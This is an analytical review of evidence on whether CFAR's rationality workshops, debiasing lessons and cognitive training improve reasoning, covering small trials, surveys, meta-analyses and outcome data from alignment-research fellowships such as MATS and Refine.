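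Another class teaches people to consult what CFAR calls the inner simulator, the part of the mind that predicts what will happen without working it out in words. For example, someone who plans to finish a grant application by Friday can imagine that it is Saturday and the application is unfinished. If that doesn't surprise them, they never really expected to finish. The first cause that comes to mind, perhaps a colleague who is always late with the budget, is the problem to fix today. The method depends on relevant experience. Most people have missed enough deadlines to predict the next one, but they have much less experience to draw on when nobody has answered a question before.

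CFAR also brought people into AI safety work. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, Salamon wrote that most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Some participants went to work at MIRI, and others helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. CFAR staff also taught at workshops that were openly part of MIRI's hiring process. LessWrong's index of posts, *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, lists a December 2016 post by Salamon called "CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety". This recruiting affects how to read the evidence, because a workshop that found MIRI a good researcher was a success for CFAR and its donors even if it didn't improve anyone's reasoning.

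### The 2012 experiment

In the summer of 2012, CFAR randomly decided whether to admit some of its applicants, and surveyed both those it admitted and those it didn't, beforehand and about a year later. A staff member wrote in an online comment that CFAR had admitted 15 people and had 17 controls. The surveys covered many topics, and after a year CFAR saw no rise in income, happiness or exercise.

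By the 16/d² rule, groups of this size can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, roughly three times what the average critical-thinking course achieves. The null results are therefore weak evidence, as the staff member acknowledged for income. Some readers asked why CFAR had measured outcomes it did not expect to change, and one thought a workshop about habits should at least get people to exercise. The staff replied that they had deliberately asked a few people many questions to find out which effects to test properly later. That is a sensible use of a small trial, but CFAR's next study was a survey without a control group.

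The 2012 experiment also included two measures that did not rely on self-report. Participants and controls asked their friends to fill in a survey about them. Before the workshops, staff also interviewed people about intellectual topics and had the interviews scored for epistemic rationality, meaning how well someone forms accurate beliefs. The interviews took a lot of work, and the scores were too unreliable to assess individuals. CFAR did not repeat the interviews after the workshops and dropped them from later surveys. Of CFAR's measures, the interviews came closest to testing the reasoning people need on questions with no known answer.

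CFAR published very little of this. The staff comment promised full results on its blog "soon", including many more negative ones, but Dan Keys, CFAR's research associate, was still putting them together in December 2015. He explained that the team had thought the study too small to be informative, and he called the decision not to write it up a mistake. No full report seems to have followed. Apart from the three null results, the public record is a footnote in *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015). There Keys mentions significant gains (p < 0.01) in emotional stability and in self-efficacy, the belief that one can meet challenges. He gives no effect sizes, does not say whether the gains were relative to the controls, and warns that a small sample with many outcomes tends to produce false positives. CFAR never published the friends' ratings or the results for two further groups that it had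 not chosen randomly, the other participants of that summer and a set of LessWrong readers.

One member of a 2012 comparison group wrote that this failure to publish made the later data harder to trust. That seems fair, because an organisation that publishes only its encouraging surveys will look effective whether or not it is, even if, as here, the others went unpublished only because nobody got round to it.

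### The 2015 survey

CFAR asked everyone who came to a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to fill in a survey about a week beforehand. Of these, 196 people did, and 135 of them (69 per cent) filled in another about a year later. Their average age was 27. Keys explains that a randomized trial would have meant keeping people who wanted to attend away for a year. The figures below are changes between the two surveys, in standard deviations of the first survey's scores.

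| What participants reported | Change |
|---|---|
| Good habits on projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| How often they find a technique that helps them | 0.34 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.16 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 (not significant) |
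| Hours of productive work | −0.10 (not significant) |

Of the 24 outcomes Keys lists, 13 improved significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Participants therefore answered differently a year later, but it is hard to say why.

Most of the gains are in participants' ratings of themselves, such as how regularly they planned out the tasks in a project and thought about obstacles in advance. Little changed in the quantities they reported, such as their income, their working hours or how many people they could confide in, though a year may be too short for a workshop to raise anyone's income. The share of participants in a romantic relationship did rise, from 58 to 67 per cent, but people in their twenties often find partners without a workshop.

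The result for techniques is somewhere between a rating and a count. Participants said they found a technique that helped them about once every 98 days before the workshop and once every 59 days afterwards. They had not heard of more techniques than before, but they said that they tried more and that a larger share worked, up from 31 per cent to 39. They may have become better at changing their own habits, or they may have become more inclined to count something as a technique because CFAR had just given them names for dozens.

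### One reasoning problem

Keys also tried to measure reasoning by performance, with survey questions on calibration, anchoring, framing and disjunctive reasoning (working through several possibilities in turn). To avoid practice effects, half the participants got each question before the workshop and the other half a year later. On calibration, anchoring and framing, the sample as a whole showed no significant bias even before the workshop, so the training had no measurable error to reduce.

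That left a single problem. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

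Before the workshop 34 per cent got this right, and a year later 43 per cent did, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.31). The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 points to a gain of 26. With about 61 people in each half, the study was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.5 standard deviations or larger, equivalent to a rise from 34 to nearly 60 per cent. CFAR would have needed more than 440 people in each half to reliably detect an effect as small as the observed 0.19.

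So the survey provides almost no evidence either way on whether the workshops improve reasoning. Keys himself says that the study did not focus on "people's epistemics". The participants were also unusual from the start. In an experiment that the psychologists Toplak and Stanovich published in 2002, only 14 per cent of people solved the same problem, compared with 46 per cent of LessWrong readers in a 2012 survey.

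### Keys's four worries

Keys lists four ways the gains could have appeared without the workshop causing them. He checks for these more carefully than most organisations would, but not all of his checks succeed.

Keys first considers whether participants might give the answer that sounds good, since the results are self-reported. He replies that the established scales track something real (people who call themselves happy have friends who agree), and that the same person answers both times, so a habit of flattering oneself should cancel out. He adds that people might exaggerate before the workshop, when they are answering the organisation that is about to teach them. But he grants that flattery doesn't cancel out if the workshop changes which answer sounds good. CFAR teaches people to plan for obstacles and to treat their emotions as useful information, so he advises putting less weight on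 the gains in those two areas, which are the two largest in the table.

Keys thought a placebo group was infeasible for an intensive workshop. A retreat of the same length on another subject would work, though it would certainly be expensive. His other remedy was to ask outsiders, so CFAR surveyed two friends of each participant before the workshop and again a year later. He expected to publish the results within weeks, but they do not seem to have appeared. This is unfortunate because friends have less reason than participants to flatter CFAR, though they may know that the participant attended.

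Drop-out could also have inflated the reported gains. If the 61 people who did not answer the second survey had not changed at all, the true gains would be 69 per cent of those reported. Keys thinks this too pessimistic, but he notes that the true gains could be even smaller, since people whose lives had gone downhill may be the least likely to reply. He estimated the missing answers from the order of replies, assuming that people who never answered resemble those who answered last. On a combined score of the measures that had improved, the first tenth to reply gained 1.29 standard deviations, about three times as much as the rest, among whom the gain declined only slightly with later replies. Extending that slight decline to the missing people lowered the average gain from 0.54 to 0.51. These figures are not comparable with the effects in the table, because Keys built the score only from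 measures that had improved and scaled it by how much people's changes varied.

He also followed up with non-respondents from the last two workshops, which raised the response rate there from 77 to 88 per cent. The average gain in those groups was again 0.54. But 11 per cent of 48 people is only about five, too few to change the average much. Drop-out probably inflated the results somewhat, but these checks can't show by how much.

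Participants might also have improved without the workshop, as people in their twenties do. Keys compared the gains with published research on personality change with age. Conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at that age, far less than the 0.24 gain in the survey, and happiness and emotional stability don't rise on average. People who pay to attend a self-improvement workshop may well improve faster than average, so Keys checked whether older participants had scored higher before the workshop, and whether those who waited longer for the second survey had gained more. The gap between surveys ranged from 190 to 564 days. He found neither pattern, which is decent evidence against slow, steady growth as the explanation for the gains.

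The similar gains after 190 and 564 days are no evidence against Keys's last worry, regression to the mean, because someone who booked a workshop when life felt stuck would probably have recovered anyway before the earliest follow-up. Keys argued that many people sign up months ahead and have time to recover before the first survey. He also asked five colleagues to rate, from −10 to 10, whether participants tend to arrive at a low or a high point in their lives. They answered +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2, and he concluded that regression had probably had little effect. But the five disagreed about the direction of the bias, so their answers are weak evidence that there was none. Feeling stuck and being dissatisfied with work, which are plausible reasons to book a rationality workshop, were also among the things that improved most.

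CFAR could have checked this with little extra work. People signed up months ahead, so it could have surveyed them at signup and again just before the workshop. Any improvement between those two surveys would have been recovery or growth.

Readers on LessWrong raised some of the same points. One argued that the lack of a significant correlation with age does not rule out age as an explanation, and that a study over time can have a control group without random assignment, such as people who wanted to attend but could not make the dates. Keys answered that such a group would be too small. CFAR had considered surveying LessWrong readers or rejected applicants instead, and might do so in future. Another reader suggested publishing the analysis plan in advance. CFAR kept the raw data private because it had promised participants confidentiality, but it planned to share the data with a few statisticians.

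The survey seems to be the last of its kind that CFAR published. Open Philanthropy granted CFAR about $1 million in 2016, according to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. In *Metrics and Milestones*, a document written for Open Philanthropy, CFAR staff promised to have clear metrics within six months, starting with participant satisfaction. A 2018 LessWrong post, *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, complained that CFAR's latest impact report did not seem to track the measures from 2015.

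### What participants and former staff say

CFAR reports on its website that alumni's average answer to "Are you glad you came?" is 9.2 out of 10. People who made friends over the four days have good reason to be glad they came, regardless of what they learned. Salamon says many guests told her they had not managed to make friends since college until they came to a workshop.

Longer accounts are more mixed. One alumnus, who had donated to CFAR for years and attended on a scholarship, wrote in 2016 that the most useful things he learned were five-second versions of the techniques, and that the conversations between classes were as useful as the classes. Another had hoped for a great epiphany and did not get one. He thought the real value was in small habits that save a little time every day, and pointed out that $3,900 would pay for most of a year at a Canadian university. Someone who attended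 a free workshop in Prague in 2022 liked it but found the techniques similar to those of a time-management course combined with group coaching.

A comment on CFAR's relaunch announcement shows why a report that a workshop changed someone's life is weak evidence that it improved their reasoning. The commenter had attended a workshop ten years earlier and enjoyed it. It finally got them to take action, but that action was studying how to make AI more capable, which they now think was harmful. They would have counted as a success in a survey of project habits.

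In reply to suggestions that the workshops are just fun parties, Salamon says that alumni have a recognisable skill they lacked when they arrived. Most people who find the lawnmower broken and the shops closed will decide that they can't mow the lawn that day. Alumni, she says, will usually realise that they could ring a gardener and offer to rent a mower, even if they decide it isn't worth it. She and a colleague used to notice this in people months or years after a workshop, but they knew who had attended and were looking for it. A researcher could test the claim by giving such problems to alumni and to people still waiting to attend, and having someone who doesn't know who is in which group count the options each person thinks of.

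Some former staff think the workshops did harm. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for several years until 2019 and wrote its handbook, commented on the relaunch that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He wrote that some staff had their own agendas, which they often did not disclose and sometimes put before the participants' interests. He did not trust some of the current team to look after people who are rethinking their lives far from home. He thought more than 95 per cent of participants had not been affected, and said he was not free to give details.

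Salamon disagreed. She wrote that she had always felt a duty of care, and that when she hoped to recruit a participant for AI safety she had generally told them so. Another person who had worked on the recruitment workshops for MIRI knew of no case in which staff had exploited or mistreated anyone, but remembered that it was awkward to have deep personal conversations with people and then decide in a staff meeting not to select them. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without details, and a follow-up survey would probably not settle it either, because people whom an organisation has hurt are unlikely to fill in its questionnaires. CFAR had already admitted mistakes in how it dealt with one member of its community. A commenter on its 2022 workshop announcement recalled that CFAR had named a lack of focus on safety and insufficient safeguards among its failings.

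Salamon also knows of two full-blown episodes of mania or psychosis during or shortly after a workshop, among about 1,800 people who attended events of four and a half days or more. Both people had had milder episodes before, and one had taken cannabis that another participant had brought. She also knows of one episode in an accepted applicant who had not yet attended. The numbers are too small to show whether the workshops raise the risk, and they include only cases she heard about. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first.

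### The relaunch

CFAR stopped its regular workshops in 2020. It held four free ones in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022 and then no more until November 2025, when it resumed in California as "A Center for Applied Rationality". The change from "the" to "a" was meant to show that it no longer saw itself as the only authority on the subject. It held another workshop near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and CFAR (2026) announced a third in the San Francisco area for 30 September to 4 October. Fees now range from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income.

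About two-thirds of the classes are old, including trigger-action plans and the inner simulator. Most of the new material is about what Salamon calls "who-ness", roughly people's pride and sense of authorship in what they do. She says CFAR has no technical concept of it yet, which will make it hard to tell whether a class has improved it.

Salamon has harshly criticized the earlier workshops. She writes that she was frightened about AI throughout, and was most interested in participants who might do AI safety work, donate or spread CFAR's ideas. In her view, staff claimed more authority than they had earned, and participants came expecting someone to do something to them. She worries that people who got used to trying odd mental exercises on CFAR's word, for the sake of distant benefits to the world, became more vulnerable to cults, and adds that she speaks "from experience". There is no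 count of how often this happened.

She also writes in CFAR's todo list that the techniques seemed to help with problems that five minutes of cleverness can solve, but made it no easier, and perhaps harder, to exercise, learn slowly from a textbook or be content in a steady job. Two alumni disagreed with her about exercise. One had exercised substantially more since attending, and the other had exercised steadily for ten years, mostly for other reasons, but had used CFAR's techniques to build the habit and to restart it after lapses. The 2012 experiment found no increase in exercise, but it was too small to settle the question.

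One of CFAR's staff had earlier suggested why years of revising the classes might not have improved them much. They said CFAR kept or dropped classes largely according to how useful the staff felt they were, and too little according to whether they helped anyone make lasting progress on real-world problems. CFAR had plenty of feedback on which classes people liked but no outcome measure comparable to the Brier score used in forecasting.

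This has not changed much. The new workshops end with a survey in which participants rate the activities and answer open-ended questions, such as who they were while they were there. The hero-and-sidekick exercise got the best ratings in November 2025. Salamon lists what data to collect as an unsolved puzzle and has asked readers for ideas. She says that CFAR likes data but does not aim to be as "data-backed" as possible, and that randomized trials have not verified most of what it teaches. One reader suggested a set of calibration and probability questions that several organisations could ask their members, so that each group's results could be compared with the others'.

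A proper trial would be slow at CFAR's present size. It planned about four workshops for 2026, with about 100 guests in total. If it randomly assigned people to attend immediately or wait, it would need about 178 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, the average for critical-thinking courses. Recruiting them would take three and a half years, or more than five if as many dropped out as in 2015. Detecting an effect of 0.5 would take 128 people in all and a little over a year. Even that is longer than CFAR's money would last, since it had enough for roughly four months at the end of 2025, and its November workshop lost about $28,000.

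## Where training transferred and where it did not

The programmes described so far differ in length, outcomes tested and comparison group, which is one reason people draw opposite conclusions from them. The table compares the main ones.

| Training | Length | Test | Distance from training | Delay | Cued? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of large numbers | 25 minutes | Everyday problems in writing | Near | None | Yes | Untrained, random | Good answers doubled |
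| Statistics course | One term | Phone survey on sports | New setting | None | No | Students called at start of term | Gains on 2 of 4 questions |
| Cost-benefit rules | Under 1 hour | Phone poll | New setting and questions | 2 weeks | No | Untrained, random | Followed the rules more often |
| Average critical-thinking course | Hours to years | General reasoning tests | Mixed | Mostly none | Yes | Mixed | 0.30 SD |
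| Argument mapping | About 120 hours | Law-school test | New subjects and format | None | Yes | Not random | About 0.4 SD |
| Judging health claims | 12 hours | New health claims | Near | 1 year | Yes | Untrained schools, random | 80% passed, against 51% |
| Philosophy major | 4 years | Graduate and law-school tests | New subjects and format | None | Yes | Other majors | 0.2 to 0.3 SD |
| Career in philosophy | Many years | Order and wording of cases | Same subject | None | No | Other academics | No less swayed |
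| Detective game | 1 hour | Bias questions | Near, some new formats | 8 weeks | Yes | Video, random | Less biased than video group |
| Detective game | 80 to 100 minutes | Racing case | New subject and form | Up to 52 days | No | Later players, not random | 59% chose badly, against 72% |
| One base-rate explanation, repeated | Under 5 minutes | Same type of problem | Near | 2 months | Yes | Untrained, random, not retested | Most of the gain kept |
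| Ten biases at once | 3 hours | One question per bias | Near | 4 weeks | Probably | Untrained, random | Gain on statistical questions only |
| Causal illusions (the ring) | One lesson | Useless treatment | New subject, same structure | 6 months | Probably | Other classes | Half the gain kept |
| Forecasting | Under 1 hour | World events | Same task, new subjects | Up to 11 months | Yes | Untrained, random | 6 to 12% better; none in one reanalysis |
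| CFAR workshop | 4 days | One logic puzzle | Far | 1 year | Probably | None | No detectable gain |

The length of the training explains little, since five minutes of explanation produced larger gains than years of philosophy. But the tests of the short lessons were also easier, and the largest gains all came on cued tests with problems much like those in the lesson. Three of the four uncued tests also showed some benefit. The exception was the test of philosophers, who had not been taught to resist the effects of order and wording.

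Chance can easily produce what look like patterns in a table like this one. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, retell a demonstration by the meta-analysis experts Schmidt and Hunter, who listed 30 computer-generated results for studies of whether satisfied employees are more committed to their employer. Every result came from the same true correlation, 0.33, with about 40 people per study, yet the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. Of the studies in large organisations, 83 per cent found a significant link, compared with half of those in small ones, and a reader could easily have invented a theory to explain the difference. The table above has half as many rows, and they differ in several ways at once. Chance is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the effects in Abrami's much larger collection of critical-thinking studies varied more than chance would produce.

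### The average debiasing lesson

The largest pooled analysis is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025). It found 54 randomized trials of debiasing lessons for students, with 10,941 participants, and combined results from 41. The average effect was g = 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained student would outscore about 60 per cent of the controls. This is close to Abrami's 0.30 for critical-thinking courses. But every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that its design or reporting left room for a distorted result. The review also found some signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

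The effect of training depended on the bias. Two of the reviewers write in a blog post, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, that confirmation bias was almost impossible to reduce. Students could understand it but still looked for information that agreed with them. The representativeness heuristic was also hard to overcome, but overconfidence responded well to training with feedback. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Swaryandini's explanation is that people go on believing a home repair will take one weekend because nobody tells them otherwise.

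Overconfidence may also be the easiest bias to appear to reduce, because a course that simply lowers people's confidence, as the one for Canadian analysts seems to have done, will look effective if they started out overconfident. Students have no equally easy way to score well on confirmation bias, because they have to look for different evidence.

The finding on confirmation bias seems to contradict the results of the detective games, which did reduce it. The teaching method may explain the difference. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes several experiments in which a game reduced confirmation bias while a professionally made video on the same biases did not. Michael Noetel, one of the Queensland reviewers, told EducationHQ that the classic university lecture was "almost the worst-case scenario" because students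 make no judgments and get no feedback, while players of games constantly have to make judgments.

The reviewers also found that lessons on several biases worked better than lessons on one. This seems to conflict with the results for Aczel's students, who learned about ten biases and mostly did not improve, and with the large gains from De Neys's single explanations. Such comparisons are usually between different studies, and most of the games taught several biases together, so the advantage may come from the games rather than from the number of biases taught.

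None of this establishes that the lessons carry over outside the classroom. Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that teaching can reduce bias on the tasks it targets, but that it is unclear whether it improves real decisions. EducationHQ contrasts their results with the view of the educational psychologist John Sweller, who, like Willingham, holds that people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it. Sweller has said that no teaching strategy has been shown to produce critical thinking. Noetel answers that nobody can teach sound decision-making without pointing out how decisions go wrong. That is a fair reason to teach students about biases, but it doesn't answer Sweller, who could accept an effect of 0.26 on targeted tasks and still doubt that the training helps with any others.

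### A strict definition of transfer

Korteling and colleagues defined transfer more strictly than most researchers. They counted it only if people behaved differently in a realistic situation outside the training, on a problem with a different structure and subject, without knowing that anyone was measuring the trained skill. They did not count answers to new questions on a similar test or to questions about how people would act. They also rejected the evidence from Aczel's team, who had asked students four weeks after the training whether they remembered deciding something differently because of it. Of the students who had compared stories about statistical biases, 58 per cent said yes, compared with 32 per cent of those who had only heard about these biases. These answers are self-reports, and students who have worked harder on a lesson may be more willing to credit it.

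Of the 52 articles the search found, 29 did not properly test debiasing, six tested only near transfer, and five tested neither transfer nor retention. The other 12 all measured retention after at least two weeks, and 11 of them used games or videos. Only the racing case at HEC Paris met the definition of transfer. Korteling and colleagues found too little evidence that debiasing substantially improves decisions in real life. They suspect that people often learn a "trick" that works in one kind of task, without changing how they think.

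They also misread the one study they accepted. They write that about 19 per cent of the students showed transfer, and call this a low number. But 19 per cent is the relative fall in the share who raced, not the share of students whose decision changed. (The journal's online abstract of the article by Sellier and colleagues gives 19 per cent where the PDF still has 29, so the journal seems to have corrected the figure there after all.)

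The search was also narrow. It required words such as "debiasing", and Korteling and colleagues left out Fong and Nisbett's two-week experiment because it dealt with reasoning more broadly, not a named bias. The 12 articles also don't include the disguised poll on cost-benefit rules or the forecasting tournament. Including these two would make the results look somewhat better, but the review's definition might have excluded them anyway, since people in the poll mostly answered questions and the forecasters knew they were being scored.

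The complaint about tricks is weaker than it sounds, because a trick that people use whenever it applies would be all that most teachers hope for. Looking for evidence against one's own view is a trick, and so is the base-rate arithmetic from the lottery example. The important measure is how often people think of a trick unprompted.

One experiment in the review included an untrained group, which the Pittsburgh studies lacked. It compared five games, including *Missing*, with a video about the same biases and a video about something else. People who watched the unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than immediately afterwards, presumably because they had practised on the tests. They improved less than people who played the games, so practice explains only some of the games' apparent benefit. In a second experiment by the same team, no game still outperformed the video on biases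 after 12 weeks.

### Exercising a capacity and teaching a rule

The strongest evidence against far transfer comes from programmes that exercise a mental capacity. Many of them train working memory, which holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. In a common exercise called n-back, people watch a stream of letters and respond whenever a letter matches the one shown, say, two steps earlier. Improving working memory is meant to help with reasoning, languages and schoolwork.

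Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.30 standard deviations, or 0.19 when they counted only studies with demanding control activities and corrected for publication bias. On tasks other than memory, the average effect was 0.12, which fell to zero after the same corrections. The average was also zero for chess, music, video games and games combined with exercise, and the differences between programmes were no larger than expected by chance. Gobet and Sala conclude that researchers should stop looking for far transfer from cognitive training.

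Some researchers disagree. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* calls the question "still hotly debated" and recommends studying how training might work. *Training Willpower* counted 16 meta-analyses, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. But its far-transfer category included other laboratory tests of mental control, which are closer to the training than schoolwork is.

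The newest analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), combined 55 studies with 3,492 people. Training on tasks like n-back improved outcomes other than memory by 0.12, and training on recalling lists improved them by 0.008, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.076). Sala's team found the same 0.12 before its corrections. Fu and colleagues did not require the control groups to do anything demanding, so participants' expectations may account for the 0.12 improvement.

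*Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (US National Institutes of Health, 2026) reports on a trial that followed 2,021 older adults for 20 years. People who did speed training, in which they practised spotting objects that flashed up ever more briefly, and who later had booster sessions had a 25 per cent lower rate of dementia diagnosis. Speed training without boosters did not have this effect, and neither did training in memory or reasoning, so only one of the six groups benefited. Even if the result holds up, delaying a disease is different from carrying a skill over to a new task.

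Debiasing lessons work differently, and Edward Thorndike's theory of common elements helps explain why the two literatures can disagree. Thorndike thought that training carries over to a new task only to the extent that the two tasks share elements. N-back and a reasoning test share little apart from a general capacity, and the meta-analyses suggest that training does not enlarge that capacity. But a rule can also be a shared element. The lottery problem and the rare-disease problem use the same arithmetic, and a student who remembers it can apply it to both without a larger memory or higher intelligence.

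The null results for brain training make it unlikely that a debiasing course improves people's thinking in general. They don't imply that rules cannot transfer. If a course does help, it must do so through particular things that people remember and apply.

A strategy can also help only with tasks similar to the one it was learned on. Gobet and Sala describe an experiment in which people learned to do n-back by picturing the items. The strategy helped on some new n-back tasks, but not on memory tasks with a different structure. Gobet and Sala leave open whether any strategies are general enough to help with many kinds of task, and whether anyone can teach them.

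### Recognising the problem

Many failures in the table are consistent with learners not noticing that a new problem has the same structure as an old one. People trained on base rates did no better on conjunction problems, and the statistics course improved answers about the Rookie of the Year but not about the squash tie-breaker. Most trained students in East Africa failed at some step when they had to find a health claim in their own lives.

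*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people can apply training to problems with a different structure. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a scripted lecture and the racing case, which participants worked through as a group. The test used card puzzles and problems like the one about the cake. The Paris experiment did the reverse, teaching with such puzzles in the game at HEC and testing with the case. Confirmation bias fell among both students of risk policy and the analysts, who made up more than half of those who assess national risks for one European country. It fell on general problems as well as on problems about floods or terrorism. But the test came straight after the lecture and there were no untrained controls, so practice and an obvious cue to apply the lesson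 may account for part of the gain.

The analysts also began with less confirmation bias than the students, even on problems unrelated to their work, and the difference remained after adjusting for age and education. Professional experience may therefore carry over to other subjects, though governments may also hire analysts who already reason well.

Two results do not fit this explanation. In the Dutch experiment with card puzzles, a hint that the lesson was relevant did not help. The professional philosophers recognised the trolley problem, but they could not notice that the order of the cases was affecting their judgments, however well they knew the problem's structure.

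The racing case fits only partly, because trained students did better even though its structure differed a good deal from the game's puzzles. However, "look for evidence against your view" applies to almost any decision, whereas a base-rate rule applies only to problems that involve base rates. Learners may find a broad rule easier to connect to a new problem, but it may then give them less precise help.

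### Feedback and varied examples

Noetel's explanation is that people improve when they make many judgments and quickly find out which were wrong. The games and the argument-mapping seminar, with its detailed written comments, fit this explanation. The philosophers fit it too, since they get hardly any feedback of this kind. The lesson with the ring fits the part about variety.

Experiments that varied the feedback are less encouraging. Korteling and colleagues describe three experiments with the game MACBETH that involved 1,949 people and measured the bias blind spot. Players who got explicit feedback on their biases improved no more than players who did not, and immediate feedback was no better than delayed feedback. Playing twice helped at first, but the advantage was gone after eight weeks. In other MACBETH experiments, on confirmation bias, the timing of feedback again made no difference,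 but playing repeatedly helped. Repetition therefore has better support than any particular kind of feedback, at least for confirmation bias.

In the forecasting tournament, untrained people gained no lasting advantage from seeing their scores for a season. People can see from a Brier score that they were wrong, but not why, which may be too little to learn from. Months of feedback do not seem necessary, since the cost-benefit lesson took less than an hour. Varied examples were also not enough for most of the ten errors that Aczel's students studied.

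### Tests that resemble the lesson

Sellier and colleagues write that, in the early research, training often failed to carry over to new problems unless it was extensive or people knew they were being tested. Most of the results in the table fit this summary. Critical-thinking courses had larger effects on tests about their own subject, and Ghasemi's students used their new logic only when asked to. The contrast between philosophy majors and professional philosophers also fits, since only the majors took exams that were explicitly presented as tests of reasoning.

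The disguised tests are the main evidence against this explanation. The sports survey, the cost-benefit poll and Truong's disguised lesson all suggest that people sometimes use a rule without being reminded of it. But the gains were modest or patchy. Most of the statistical answers about the Rookie of the Year were vague, and most of the trained students in the racing case still chose to race.

This explanation overlaps with the one about recognising the problem, because a learner who gets a cue doesn't have to recognise the problem unaided. The table cannot separate the two, since most of the cued tests were also near the training. An experiment could separate them by training people, waiting several months, and then giving a random half of them a hint before a new kind of problem. If the hint helped, the other half would have kept the skill but not thought to use it. If it did not, either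 they had forgotten the skill or it had never been general enough for the new problem. The Dutch experiment tried hints only minutes after the lesson, before anyone had time to forget it.

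## What the evidence implies for training conceptual alignment researchers

Several programmes have tried to train alignment researchers, and some also taught general reasoning. They have published counts of jobs, papers and satisfied participants, but none seems to have tested whether its graduates reason better.

### What the programmes have counted

CFAR and MIRI jointly ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program every year from 2015 to 2019. In 2016, 14 people spent 16 days on a CFAR retreat, a short course on MIRI's research agenda, joint research, and activities such as forecasting practice. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the previous year's programme had brought MIRI one full-time and two part-time researchers. By 2019 one stated aim was deconfusion. MIRI (2019) wanted fellows to get better at noticing "where the dots don't actually connect" and at asking why they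 believed their own predictions about AI. CFAR's *August Newsletter* reports that 31 people took part that year and that some of their practice essays are on LessWrong. Neither organisation seems to have published any measure of whether the fellows got better at deconfusion.

The two organisations also ran a free workshop called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. MIRI's web page for the workshop describes four days of talks, classes and discussions, and dates the last workshops to early 2020. CFAR (2019) reported that about half of the material was rationality training and half was about alignment. Twelve graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research by then, and CFAR judged that the workshop had played a real part in nine of these cases. It did not give the number of participants alongside these figures, so we can't calculate a success rate. CFAR also thought that the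 workshop helped people reason better about alignment, but it offered no measurement and admitted to "limited ability to track the effects of our workshops".

CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five organisations and found that 38 had attended a workshop of some kind, so the workshops did reach the field. But people already heading for alignment research were the most likely to attend, and MIRI, one of the five organisations, used the workshops to recruit.

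Refine, an incubator that the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022, dealt only with conceptual research. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* describes a plan to teach participants very little and give them a lot of feedback on their own ideas, so that they would produce new research approaches. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser judged that none of the five participants had met this aim. Two were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically new ones, one was still developing an idea, one had moved into building up the field, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts. All five said that they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. The aim was very ambitious for a group of five, but these results show that a very positive exit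 survey is weak evidence that a programme achieved its aim.

Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong website, designs exercises for people who get little feedback in their real work. He solves puzzles with known answers, such as those in the book *Thinking Physics*. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* describes how he checks whether he is getting better at the puzzles and then whether he seems to be getting better at his day job. The post *Exercise* challenges readers to design training that lets them solve the book's problems fairly reliably. Arnold also runs planning exercises with a puzzle game. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and Cope* reports that participants had expected to make surprising errors but were still shaken by the kinds they made. These are anecdotes, and Arnold does not seem to have published anyone's scores.

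The most data come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a fellowship in which people do research under a mentor for ten to twelve weeks. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and 68 per cent had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. Seventy-eight per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure combines people who thought that was likely with people who thought it was only possible.

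MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. MATS (2026) analysed 106 of them by cohort and found that about 64 per cent of these respondents had published something since the fellowship. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that alumni name skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the other answers are added together. The employment figures also conflict. The breakdown by cohort puts 83 to 100 per cent of respondents at AI safety organisations, while the text gives 50 to 80 per cent or more. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to answer.

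MATS reports in its recruitment material that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 graduates work directly in AI safety or security. Chris Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that about 80 per cent were still in the field. If very different fellowships have similar placement rates, the rate may depend mostly on who applies.

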